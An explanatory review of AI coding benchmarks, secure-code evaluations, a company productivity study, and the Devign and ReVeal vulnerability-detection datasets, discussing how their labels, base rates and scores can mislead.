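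After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the problem, breaking other code, or having poor code quality, for example if it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Low-coverage tests, which other researchers have found in SWE-bench Verified, would explain such cases. More of Claude Opus 4's patches had only quality problems, and Sonnet 4.5 did better on quality too. GPT-5's code quality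 was clearly lower than that of the Anthropic models.

The study favoured the models in some ways. For instance, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after reading a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

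Benchmark makers have started to include maintainers' standards in the score. More than 20 open-source developers wrote FrontierCode's tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch must pass hidden tests and satisfy a maintainer's marking scheme, which covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. The marking scheme can catch faults that tests miss, but marking is more subjective than testing.

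### Is working code also secure?

Functional tests rarely include an attack, so researchers have built benchmarks that separately test whether the same code works and whether it is secure. BaxBench, an early example, has models write the server side of web applications, then runs attacks designed by security experts against them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took their tasks from real security fixes. Vibe coding means asking an AI agent for software in plain language and hardly checking the code. They collected over 20,000 commits that fixed security flaws and kept those that came from Python projects and also changed the tests. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix and removed the feature that contained the flaw. An AI agent then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning the security risk.

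SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks by Zhao and colleagues, uses two sets of tests. A project's existing tests check whether the new code works, and tests from the commit that fixed a security flaw check whether the new code has that flaw. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original flawed code passed the first set and failed the second, while the repaired code passed both. They also rewrote security tests that depended too closely on how the original programmer fixed the flaw.

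SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, the most of any agent in the main comparison, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. In one task, the agent had to write Django's password-checking function. The secure version runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

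Endor Labs, a software security company, has since run the SusVibes tasks on newer models. The first two rows below come from its *AI code security benchmark* and date from February and March 2026. The other rows come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), published in September. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
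|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

Opus 4.6 wrote working code far more often than Sonnet 4, but its working code was hardly any more likely to be secure. The models from later in 2026 improved on both measures. Small differences in the table mean little, because Endor Labs has revised its scoring. For example, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) lists that model at 37.4% instead of 36.9%. Endor Labs also sells security products, so it benefits from drawing attention to insecure code.

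The September scores exclude passes in which an agent seems to have remembered or looked up the original fix. This exclusion changes which model ranks first. If those passes counted, Opus 5 would score 46.4% for secure code and Fable 5.1 would score 41.3%.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of programming. It turns each of 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks: writing the missing functions, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security, whereas Endor Labs tells the agent to follow security best practices.

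| Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% |

Of the six models, Kimi-K3 scored highest for working code and lowest for code that was also secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer tasks than Kimi-K3 but did better on security. At least among these models, a functional score is a poor guide to which one writes the safest code.

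Kimi-K3 left a serious flaw in one task despite careful work. The task was to write a Java program that imports settings from files that users upload. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its program read the files with a parser that by default creates any kind of program object named in the text, so a malicious file could create new files on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same parser and passed both sets of tests.

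The models did best where the protection is a routine part of the code, such as checking that a list isn't empty before reading from it. About 34% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors produced code that both worked and was secure, compared with 2% for tasks in which a server must refuse to fetch certain addresses and under 1% for tasks in which the program should withhold sensitive information. In the last two kinds of task, the programmer has to decide who may see or do what, and the instructions didn't specify this.

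Much of the problem is that the instructions don't ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence telling the agent to avoid any plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for secure, working code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its score for working code fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models improved by 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet, an older model, exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

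Training may also help. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes training agents to plan and test for security requirements that the user hasn't stated. The trained agents wrote secure, working code more often and did no worse on SWE-bench Verified, so it may be possible to get safer code without losing functional skill.

The researchers chose features where a programmer had once made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with larger fixes, so these figures don't measure the share of all AI-written code that is secure. They also don't show that models write less secure code than people, because the original human code failed the same security tests by design. A fair comparison would need programmers to attempt the tasks from the same instructions.

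### Do teams produce more?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers in controlled experiments completed isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But in METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that its later study of maintainers makes the slowdown a little less surprising, because a patch that passes the tests may still need a lot of work.

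METR's *February 2026 progress report* lists an update on this research and an exploratory attempt to estimate time savings from coding agent transcripts.

He and colleagues had much more data, 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, but no random assignment. They studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

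| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output about 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI accounted for a one-time rise of about 12%, and the rest was linked to how much each developer used the tools. In a separate comparison, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light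 users gained nothing.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use.

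Pull requests got larger, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change stayed about the same. But this share is a crude measure of quality, because it misses unnoticed bugs and code that will be hard to maintain, and a company that reviews its code less closely may find fewer reasons to undo it.

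The study also included a rough test of whether better models lead to more output. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out during the study period. After each release, He and colleagues found no clear extra gain among developers who used AI compared with those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the new models made no difference, because the company's records do not include which model anyone used, and by the end only 36 developers in the comparison worked without AI.

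The type of project mattered more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. It may also help explain why experiments on small, self-contained tasks find large gains.

AI can increase the amount of code written by more than it increases finished software. In a 2026 study that MIT Sloan reported in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so review is one place where the extra code can pile up.

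### The case that benchmarks track ability

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, as with HumanEval+ and the easy LiveCodeBench problems. This would be unlikely if each benchmark measured only familiarity with its own tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on several broad measures of ability, apparently from about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the same may not be true of tasks whose answers are hard to check. Scores could also rise together partly because developers train their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

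METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, and usually a larger share of shorter ones. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it has had to add harder ones as models improved.

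*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means doubling every 3.6 months, and METR reported the same doubling time in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and this kind of progress cannot come from memorising the answers to SWE-bench.

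But a time horizon also depends on what counts as success. In its study of maintainers, METR calculated horizons for the SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, first counting every patch that passed the tests as a success and then counting only patches that a maintainer accepted.

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
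| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last or joint last on both measures, so the tests reflected some real improvement. They were much less reliable for GPT-5, which falls from second place to joint last when maintainers judge the work. The individual figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths. METR considers the large gap between the columns reliable, but not any difference in their growth rates.

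### Why both can be true

A benchmark can track real progress in writing code even if that progress has a much smaller effect on how fast software gets finished. Suppose a change takes ten hours of work: four to write the code and six to agree on what it should do, review it and release it. If a model makes the writing four times as fast, the change takes seven hours instead of ten. Even if the model wrote the code instantly, the change would still take six hours, unless the other steps also sped up or people skipped some of them.

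Faster work elsewhere does not make up for a lack of security skills. Functional tests do not measure security, so training a model only to pass them does not directly teach it to write secure code, though it may still learn some safe habits. Functional and security scores can rise together, as they did recently on SusVibes, but Kimi-K3's results show that one does not guarantee the other.

All these studies used models that now have successors. METR's trial tested tools from early 2025, and its maintainers saw nothing newer than Sonnet 4.5. The newest model in the paper by Zhao and colleagues was Gemini 3 Pro, and the data from He and colleagues end in April 2026. Even the models with the best security results, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, are no longer their developers' latest.

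Some of the findings will probably become outdated sooner than others. The best models now write secure code for about three times as many SusVibes tasks as the best agents did in the original paper. Maintainers would probably accept more patches from current models than from those that METR tested. Better models are less likely to end the shortage of reviewers, because a model that writes good code faster gives people more code to check.

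## Devign: labelling functions from security fixes

Devign is both a dataset of C functions, each labelled vulnerable or not vulnerable, and a neural network for telling them apart. Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced both in *Devign* (2019). The dataset became a standard test for vulnerability detectors, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) still describes it as widely recognised. Its labels come from programmers' past security fixes. This method makes it easy to label thousands of functions, but it also marks some harmless ones as vulnerable.

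### Problems with earlier data

Some earlier datasets consisted of artificial examples, which Zhou and colleagues criticized as far simpler than real programs. Some of the examples contain the words "good" and "bad" to mark safe and unsafe code, so a detector could learn to look for those words.

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* compares an artificial example of a vulnerability with a real one. In the artificial example, a short loop moves a pointer along a piece of text, and the function then tries to free the memory from the pointer's new position instead of from the start. The whole mistake fits in a few lines. The real example is CVE-2020-8597, a flaw in a Linux program that manages network connections. The program checks the length of an incoming name, but the check can never trigger because an earlier line has already ruled out the case it tests for. To notice this, a reader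 has to work out how three different lengths are related.

Other datasets, such as the Draper dataset of over 1.2 million functions, contain real code, but their labels come from static analysers, programs that search code for likely mistakes without running it. Static analysers raise many false alarms, and a detector trained on their labels may learn to repeat those false alarms.

### From commits to labels

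Zhou and colleagues instead used the commit histories of four large C projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg, the network analyser Wireshark, and QEMU, which simulates one computer on another. They kept the 48,687 commits whose messages matched a list of security keywords, such as "injection" and "DoS" (denial of service, an attack that stops a service from working).

Four professional security researchers then decided which of these commits fixed a vulnerability. They labelled and cross-checked the commits in two rounds, which took 600 working hours in total, or about 44 seconds per commit.

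In the last step, Zhou and colleagues used a fixed rule to label the functions that each commit changed, taking each function as it was just before the change. If the commit fixed a vulnerability, all of these functions got the label 1, for vulnerable; otherwise they all got the label 0. The security researchers judged the commits, and the function labels followed from this rule, though later papers often call the functions manually labelled.

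Take an invented commit to a video player. The variable `title` has room for 64 bytes.

```diff
Prevent DoS from overlong titles

 void read_title(char *title, const char *data, size_t length) {
+    if (length > 63)
+        length = 63;
     memcpy(title, data, length);
     title[length] = '\0';
 }

 int is_video(int type) {
-    int result = (type == 1);
-    return result;
+    return type == 1;
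 }
```

The commit adds the lines marked with a plus sign and removes those marked with a minus sign. It gives `read_title` a missing length check. The programmer also shortened `is_video` while working on the file, without changing what it does.

| Code | In the dataset? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `read_title` before the commit | Yes | 1 (vulnerable) |
| `is_video` before the commit | Yes | 1 (vulnerable) |
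| Both functions after the commit | No | None |
| Functions the commit did not change | No | None |

The label for `read_title` is right, but `is_video` is mislabelled. Researchers later checked samples of the labels by hand to see how common such errors are.

The functions labelled 0 are also not typical of the project's code, because they come from commits that mentioned a security keyword but turned out not to fix a vulnerability. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* adds that the data leaves out the unchanged functions around a vulnerable one, so a detector trained on it may be worse at telling the vulnerable function from those around it.

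### Four projects, two of them public

| Project | Commits after keyword filter | Fixing commits | Functions | Vulnerable functions | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 12,811 | 8,647 | 16,583 | 11,198 (68%) | No |
| QEMU | 11,910 | 4,932 | 15,645 | 6,648 (42%) | Yes |
| Wireshark | 10,004 | 3,814 | 20,021 | 6,386 (32%) | No |
| FFmpeg | 13,962 | 5,962 | 6,716 | 3,420 (51%) | Yes |
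| Total | 48,687 | 23,355 | 58,965 | 27,652 (47%) | |

The percentages depend on which commits passed the keyword filter and how many functions each commit changed, so they do not measure how common vulnerabilities are in these projects.

Zhou and colleagues released only the FFmpeg and QEMU data, so later results reported "on Devign" normally leave out Linux and Wireshark. The reported size of the public part also varies. The full version has 27,318 functions, but many papers give 22,361, the sum of the QEMU and FFmpeg rows in the table.

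The smaller figure includes only functions that Zhou and colleagues could use in their model, which takes each function as a graph. They made the graphs with a program called Joern and dropped the functions it could not process. To save computing time, they also dropped functions whose graphs had more than 500 nodes, about 15% of the total. *Software Vulnerability Detection via Deep Learning over Disaggregated Code Graph Representation* (2021) applied similar filters and kept 21,020 functions.

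The smaller version leaves out nearly a third of the 9,769 FFmpeg functions that Guo and colleagues count in the full version, compared with about 11% of the QEMU functions. Because many of the longest functions are missing, a score on the smaller version is not directly comparable with a score on all 27,318 functions.

### Code as a graph

The Devign model turns each function into a graph, whereas earlier neural detectors mostly read code as a flat sequence of words. The graph's nodes are pieces of syntax, such as a condition, an assignment or a variable name. Links between nodes show which pieces are part of others, the order in which statements can run (control flow), where the program sets a value and later uses it (data flow), and the order in which the words are written. In an example from the paper, a function sets a variable to 32,767, the largest number it can hold, and then adds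 a second number to it if the second number is positive. Data-flow links connect the first value to the addition that makes it overflow, and control-flow links show when the addition runs. The model describes each node with a list of numbers, which it updates six times using information from neighbouring nodes. A final stage, the Conv module, selects the most useful features and computes the probability that the function is vulnerable.

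### Scores when nearly half the functions are vulnerable

Zhou and colleagues trained the model on a random 75% of the functions and tested it on the other 25%, both for each project and for all four combined. The last column of the table gives the approximate F1 of a program that flags every function as vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each project.

| Data | Accuracy | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
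|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 79.58% | 84.97% | 81% |
| QEMU | 74.33% | 73.07% | 60% |
| Wireshark | 81.32% | 67.96% | 48% |
| FFmpeg | 69.58% | 73.55% | 67% |
| Combined | 72.26% | 73.26% | 64% |

Devign's high F1 on Linux is more likely due to the base rate than to the project's good coding style, which Zhou and colleagues credit. Of the Linux functions, 68% are vulnerable, so flagging every function already gives an F1 of 81%. Compared with flagging everything, Devign did best on Wireshark, where its F1 was about 20 points higher.

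Devign's accuracy averaged 10.51 percentage points higher than that of four earlier methods across the five datasets. Its lead over the best of them was smaller. On the combined data, a network that reads code as text scored 69.57% for accuracy and 68.65% for F1. Devign's graph network without the Conv module scored 70.35% and 69.37%, less than one point higher on each, so the graph alone did not account for most of Devign's lead.

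Yedida, Yang and Menzies (2021), in *Old but Gold*, tried a much simpler neural network on the two public projects. Its F1 was 73% on QEMU, the same as Devign's, and 67% on FFmpeg, compared with Devign's 74%. However, flagging every FFmpeg function as vulnerable would also score about 67%. Training took about 205 seconds, while Devign ran overnight. Devign's code was not public, so Yedida and colleagues could not reproduce its results and used the published scores for comparison.

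### Scores when one function in ten is vulnerable

Zhou and colleagues also sampled their test data so that only 10% of the functions were vulnerable, a share based on an earlier study of industrial software. On the combined data, Devign's F1 fell from 73.26% to 27.25%. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 72.26% to 75.56%, but a program that labelled every function as not vulnerable would have reached 90%.

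These figures imply that Devign found about 46% of the vulnerable functions and that about 19% of its alarms were correct. On the original mix, the same calculation gives 81% and 67%. The lower base rate explains most of the fall in F1, which would have dropped to about 32% even if Devign had kept its original recall and false-alarm rate.

The other tools did worse. The free static analysers Cppcheck and Flawfinder had F1 scores of 2.27% and 10.41%, and an unnamed commercial analyser had 4.01%. Cppcheck found no vulnerabilities in three of the four projects. Three earlier neural detectors scored between 16% and 18%. Flagging every function as vulnerable would score about 18%, so Devign was the only tool that clearly beat this.

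A base rate of 10% is still high compared with Guo and colleagues' estimate that one function in 500 is vulnerable. At that lower rate, Devign would raise about 230 false alarms for every vulnerable function it found, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate as in the 10% test.

In a final test, Zhou and colleagues collected the ten latest CVEs for each project and ran Devign on the 112 functions that the fixes had changed. It flagged 83 of them (74.11%), which they took as a sign that the model could discover new vulnerabilities. But all 112 functions counted as vulnerable, so the test measured recall and not false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The fixes also changed nearly three functions per CVE on average, so some of the 112 may have been harmless functions like `is_video`.

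### CodeXGLUE and the move to language models

Most language-model researchers know the dataset through *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten programming tasks for comparing models on the same data. *CodeXGLUE* combines the FFmpeg and QEMU functions into a task called defect detection. Zhou and colleagues had not published an official test set for these projects, so Lu and colleagues shuffled all 27,318 functions and assigned 80% to training, 10% to validation (checking a model during development) and 10% to testing. Anyone can download this version from Hugging Face.

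CodeXGLUE ranks models on this task by accuracy alone. Lu and colleagues added a small classifier to the code model CodeBERT and fine-tuned it (trained it further for this specific task) on the labelled functions.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 59.37% |
| TextCNN | 60.69% |
| RoBERTa | 61.05% |
| CodeBERT | 62.08% |

BiLSTM and TextCNN are older types of neural network, and RoBERTa is a language model for ordinary text. Answering "not vulnerable" every time would score about 54%, and even CodeBERT scored only about eight points higher. The test set has about 2,700 functions, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 1.8 points either way. CodeBERT's 1.4-point lead over TextCNN could therefore be due to chance.

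CodeBERT's score is also about ten points below the 72.26% that Zhou and colleagues reported for Devign, but the tests differed. Devign's score covers functions from Linux and Wireshark and excludes the largest functions. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it processes only part of any longer function.

The random shuffle may make the CodeXGLUE task easier than detecting vulnerabilities in practice. If two commits changed the same function, the dataset can contain two nearly identical versions, and the shuffle can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The labels also do not record the type of weakness, so readers cannot tell from a score which kinds of vulnerability a model recognises.

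A ready-made task with a fixed split was convenient for developers of new language models. *CoTexT* (2021), which describes an early model trained on both code and text, used defect detection as one of its four types of test. In *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), Akli, Cordy and colleagues fine-tuned four code models on Devign and three other code-analysis tasks. They also gave the test questions to larger general-purpose models, with up to 34 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. The larger models did worse on the classification tasks than even a fine-tuned model of about one billion parameters.

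The small models may have scored higher because fine-tuning gave them thousands of examples of how this dataset assigns labels, including its mistakes, rather than because they were better at recognising vulnerabilities. A model without fine-tuning has to rely on what it learned about security in earlier training. If a harmless function has the label 1, a model that correctly classifies it as harmless loses a point.

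Models trained on Devign may also work less well on other software. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) trained four detectors on Devign and three other datasets, and found that they generalised poorly from one dataset to another. *BioDefect* (2026) took models fine-tuned on Devign and tested them on bioinformatics programs, which analyse biological data such as DNA. The models did worse there than on Devign's own test set. Larger language models did better than smaller ones on these programs, but their performance dropped too.

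## ReVeal: testing detectors on Chromium and Debian code

By 2020, several research groups had reported neural-network detectors with accuracy of up to 95%, mostly on artificial code or simplified excerpts from real programs. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked how well these detectors would find vulnerabilities in real software. They built a dataset to test this and a detector of their own, and called both ReVeal. The dataset's functions come from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and from the Debian version of the Linux kernel. Researchers still use the dataset. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tests combinations of language models on it, and *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* (2026) uses it to train and study a newer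 type of neural network.

### Old, fixed and unchanged functions

Chakraborty and colleagues collected patches from Chromium's bug tracker and Debian's security tracker, and kept those labeled "security". As in Devign, the old version of every function that a patch changed counts as vulnerable. ReVeal also includes the fixed versions of these functions and the unchanged functions in the same files, all labeled clean.

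In the paper's example, a file contains three functions called `ham`, `spam` and `egg`, and a security patch changes only `ham`.

| Function | Label in ReVeal | Included under Devign's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| `ham` before the patch | Vulnerable | Yes |
| `ham` after the patch | Clean | No |
| `spam` (unchanged) | Clean | No |
| `egg` (unchanged) | Clean | No |

The unchanged functions supply the surrounding code that Chakraborty and colleagues found missing from Devign's data. They also hoped that a detector trained on both versions of `ham` would learn what a fix looks like.

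The ReVeal paper counts 18,169 functions, of which 9.16% are vulnerable, but the released files contain more. Haque, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks*, list 22,734 functions. Of these, 4,436 come from Chromium, with 825 (19%) vulnerable, and 18,298 come from Debian, with 1,415 (8%) vulnerable. The smaller total probably leaves out functions that ReVeal's software could not turn into graphs. When Haque and colleagues removed very large graphs and functions without a usable control-flow graph, 17,711 remained.

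In ReVeal, 9% of functions are vulnerable, which is much closer to the rate in ordinary code than Devign's 46%. It is still far above Guo and colleagues' estimate of one vulnerable function in 500, because ReVeal includes only files that needed a security patch.

### Published scores against real code

Chakraborty and colleagues tested four detectors. VulDeePecker and SySeVR analyze slices, which are the lines of a program connected to a risky operation such as a memory access. A detector by Russell and colleagues represents a function as a sequence of tokens, and Devign represents it as a graph.

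In the first experiment, the researchers trained each detector on the kind of data its developers had used and tested it on real code. F1 fell by about 73% on average, relative to the published scores. In the second, they retrained the detectors on part of the real code and tested them on the rest, repeating this 30 times with different random splits. F1 still fell by about 54% on average. Both averages include tests on the public Devign data as well as on ReVeal, while the table shows F1 on ReVeal alone.

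| Detector (original training data) | Published F1 | As trained | Retrained on ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker (NVD and SARD) | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| SySeVR (NVD and SARD) | 85.2% | 10.4% | 30.3% |
| Russell and colleagues (Juliet) | 84.0% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Russell and colleagues (Draper) | 56.6% | 23.7% | 15.2% |
| Devign (FFmpeg and QEMU) | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% |

A program that flagged every function in ReVeal would have an F1 of about 17%. Without retraining, only the detector trained on Draper beat that. After retraining, SySeVR and Devign did clearly better than flagging everything, but VulDeePecker and the detector by Russell and colleagues did not.

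VulDeePecker's precision was 86.9% in its developers' own tests. On ReVeal it fell to 11.12%, and retraining raised it only to 17.68%. About 9% of the functions in ReVeal are vulnerable, so an alarm from the original VulDeePecker was only slightly more reliable than picking a function at random.

The lower base rate explains only part of this drop. About 31% of VulDeePecker's original examples were vulnerable, according to Chakraborty and colleagues. If the detector had kept the recall and false-alarm rate implied by its published scores, its precision on ReVeal would have been about 60%. The rest of the drop must come from worse performance on the new code.

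Devign's result is less surprising, because its F1 had already fallen to 27.25% in Zhou and colleagues' own test with 10% vulnerable functions.

### The attempt to reproduce Devign

Zhou and colleagues had not released Devign's code or exact settings. Chakraborty and colleagues tried several times to contact them, without success, and then rebuilt the model from the paper's description. On the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, the rebuilt model had an F1 of 57.18% and an accuracy of 58.57%, compared with the published figures of 73.26% and 72.26%.

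These published figures combine all four of Devign's projects. That probably doesn't explain the gap, since Zhou and colleagues also reported an F1 of about 73% on FFmpeg and QEMU separately. The rebuilt version did worse than flagging every function as vulnerable, which would give an F1 of about 62%.

The failure does not prove that the original results were wrong, because a missing setting can greatly change a neural network's results. But other researchers could not check the higher score, and many later comparisons used the rebuilt version. One of these, *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), reported an average F1 of 59% for it. Because the study used the same code, its score confirms that the code gives similar results each time, but not that it matches the original Devign.

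### Why the detectors did so badly

Duplicate samples were one cause. If copies of a sample land in both the training set and the test set, a detector can score well by memorizing it. Some detectors create duplicates by replacing the names in a program with generic ones before training, so `age = limit` and `size = maximum` both become `VAR1 = VAR2`. Different slices can also contain the same lines. After this preparation, 68.63% of the samples in Juliet, an artificial dataset, were duplicates, as were 67.33% of VulDeePecker's. The real code contained few duplicates before preparation, 0.6% in ReVeal and 0.2% in the Devign data, but VulDeePecker's preparation raised ReVeal's share to 25.85%.

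Class imbalance was another cause. When nine in ten functions are clean, a detector can reduce its training errors by rarely flagging a function as vulnerable. The retrained VulDeePecker found only about 14% of the vulnerable functions, although 89% of its classifications were correct.

Chakraborty and colleagues also checked which parts of the code influenced the detectors' predictions. One function from the Draper dataset reports whether a network connection uses Ethernet or InfiniBand. It writes the answer with `sprintf`, a C function that does not check whether the text fits in the available memory. The token-based detector correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but it gave the most weight to the lines that look up the connection type, which are unrelated to the supposed flaw, rather than to the `sprintf` calls.

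It is doubtful that the function in this example is flawed, because Draper's labels come from static analysers and the function writes only short, fixed words. The detector's attention to irrelevant code would still be a problem on functions with real flaws. In an FFmpeg function where the token-based detectors missed a vulnerability, the graph-based model found it and gave the most weight to lines that share data with the faulty line. These two hand-picked cases illustrate the difference between the methods but don't show how common it is.

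### The ReVeal model

Much like Devign, the ReVeal detector starts with a graph of the function in which each node takes in information from its neighbours. It then adds up the nodes' values to get one list of numbers for the whole function.

Next, ReVeal rebalances the training data with a standard technique called SMOTE, which deletes some clean examples and creates artificial vulnerable ones. SMOTE makes each artificial example by choosing values between the numbers that represent two similar vulnerable functions.

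A final network learns to move the two classes apart. In simplified notation, training minimises this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.5\,\left|D_{\text{same}} - D_{\text{different}} + 0.5\right| + 0.001\,L_{\text{size}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. In the second, *D*<sub>same</sub> is the distance between a function and another with the same label, and *D*<sub>different</sub> is its distance from one with the opposite label. This term is smallest when the function with the opposite label is 0.5 farther away than the one with the same label. The last term keeps the numbers from growing too large.

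On the ReVeal dataset, the model had a median F1 of 41.25%, about 11 percentage points above SySeVR and Devign. For every 100 vulnerable functions, it would find about 61 and raise about 136 false alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model to see which ones helped.

| Version of the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30.91% | 60.91% | 41.25% |
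| Without the graph network | 29.48% | 57.69% | 39.09% |
| Simpler classifier (SVM) as the last stage | 29.42% | 61.20% | 39.85% |
| Without rebalancing | 46.23% | 15.09% | 22.44% |

Rebalancing the training data made by far the largest difference. Without it, ReVeal scored below the retrained SySeVR and Devign, which apparently did not use rebalancing either. Much of ReVeal's lead may therefore come from a standard technique that the other detectors could also have used.

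On the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, ReVeal had an F1 of 64.42%, only about two points better than flagging everything. This score was too high because the original code leaked information from the test data into training, an error ReVeal's developers confirmed after Steenhoek and colleagues found it. With the leak fixed, the F1 was 56%, slightly below the rebuilt Devign's 59%. When Steenhoek and colleagues trained the model three times, changing only the random starting point, its predictions changed for half of the test functions. They did not repeat the Chromium and Debian experiment, so it is unclear how much the leak affected the 41.25%.

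### Weak points in the dataset

An unchanged function labeled "clean" may still contain an undiscovered flaw. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* describes how this leads to contradictory labels. Suppose one patch fixes `ham` and leaves `spam` alone, so `spam` is labeled "clean". If a later patch fixes a flaw in `spam`, the same code enters the dataset again as "vulnerable". This happened to 15% of ReVeal's vulnerable samples.

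The vulnerable labels have the same weakness as Devign's, since a patch may also change harmless functions. About a fifth of ReVeal's patches changed more than 12 functions, so Chakraborty and colleagues tried leaving out every patch that changed more than one. The model's F1 fell from 41.25% to 26.33%, but they found it somewhat reassuring that rebalancing, the graph network and the final stage all still helped. The large drop could be because the smaller dataset had fewer examples to learn from and probably a lower base rate, or because the model had previously benefited from having functions from the same patch in both the training and test data.

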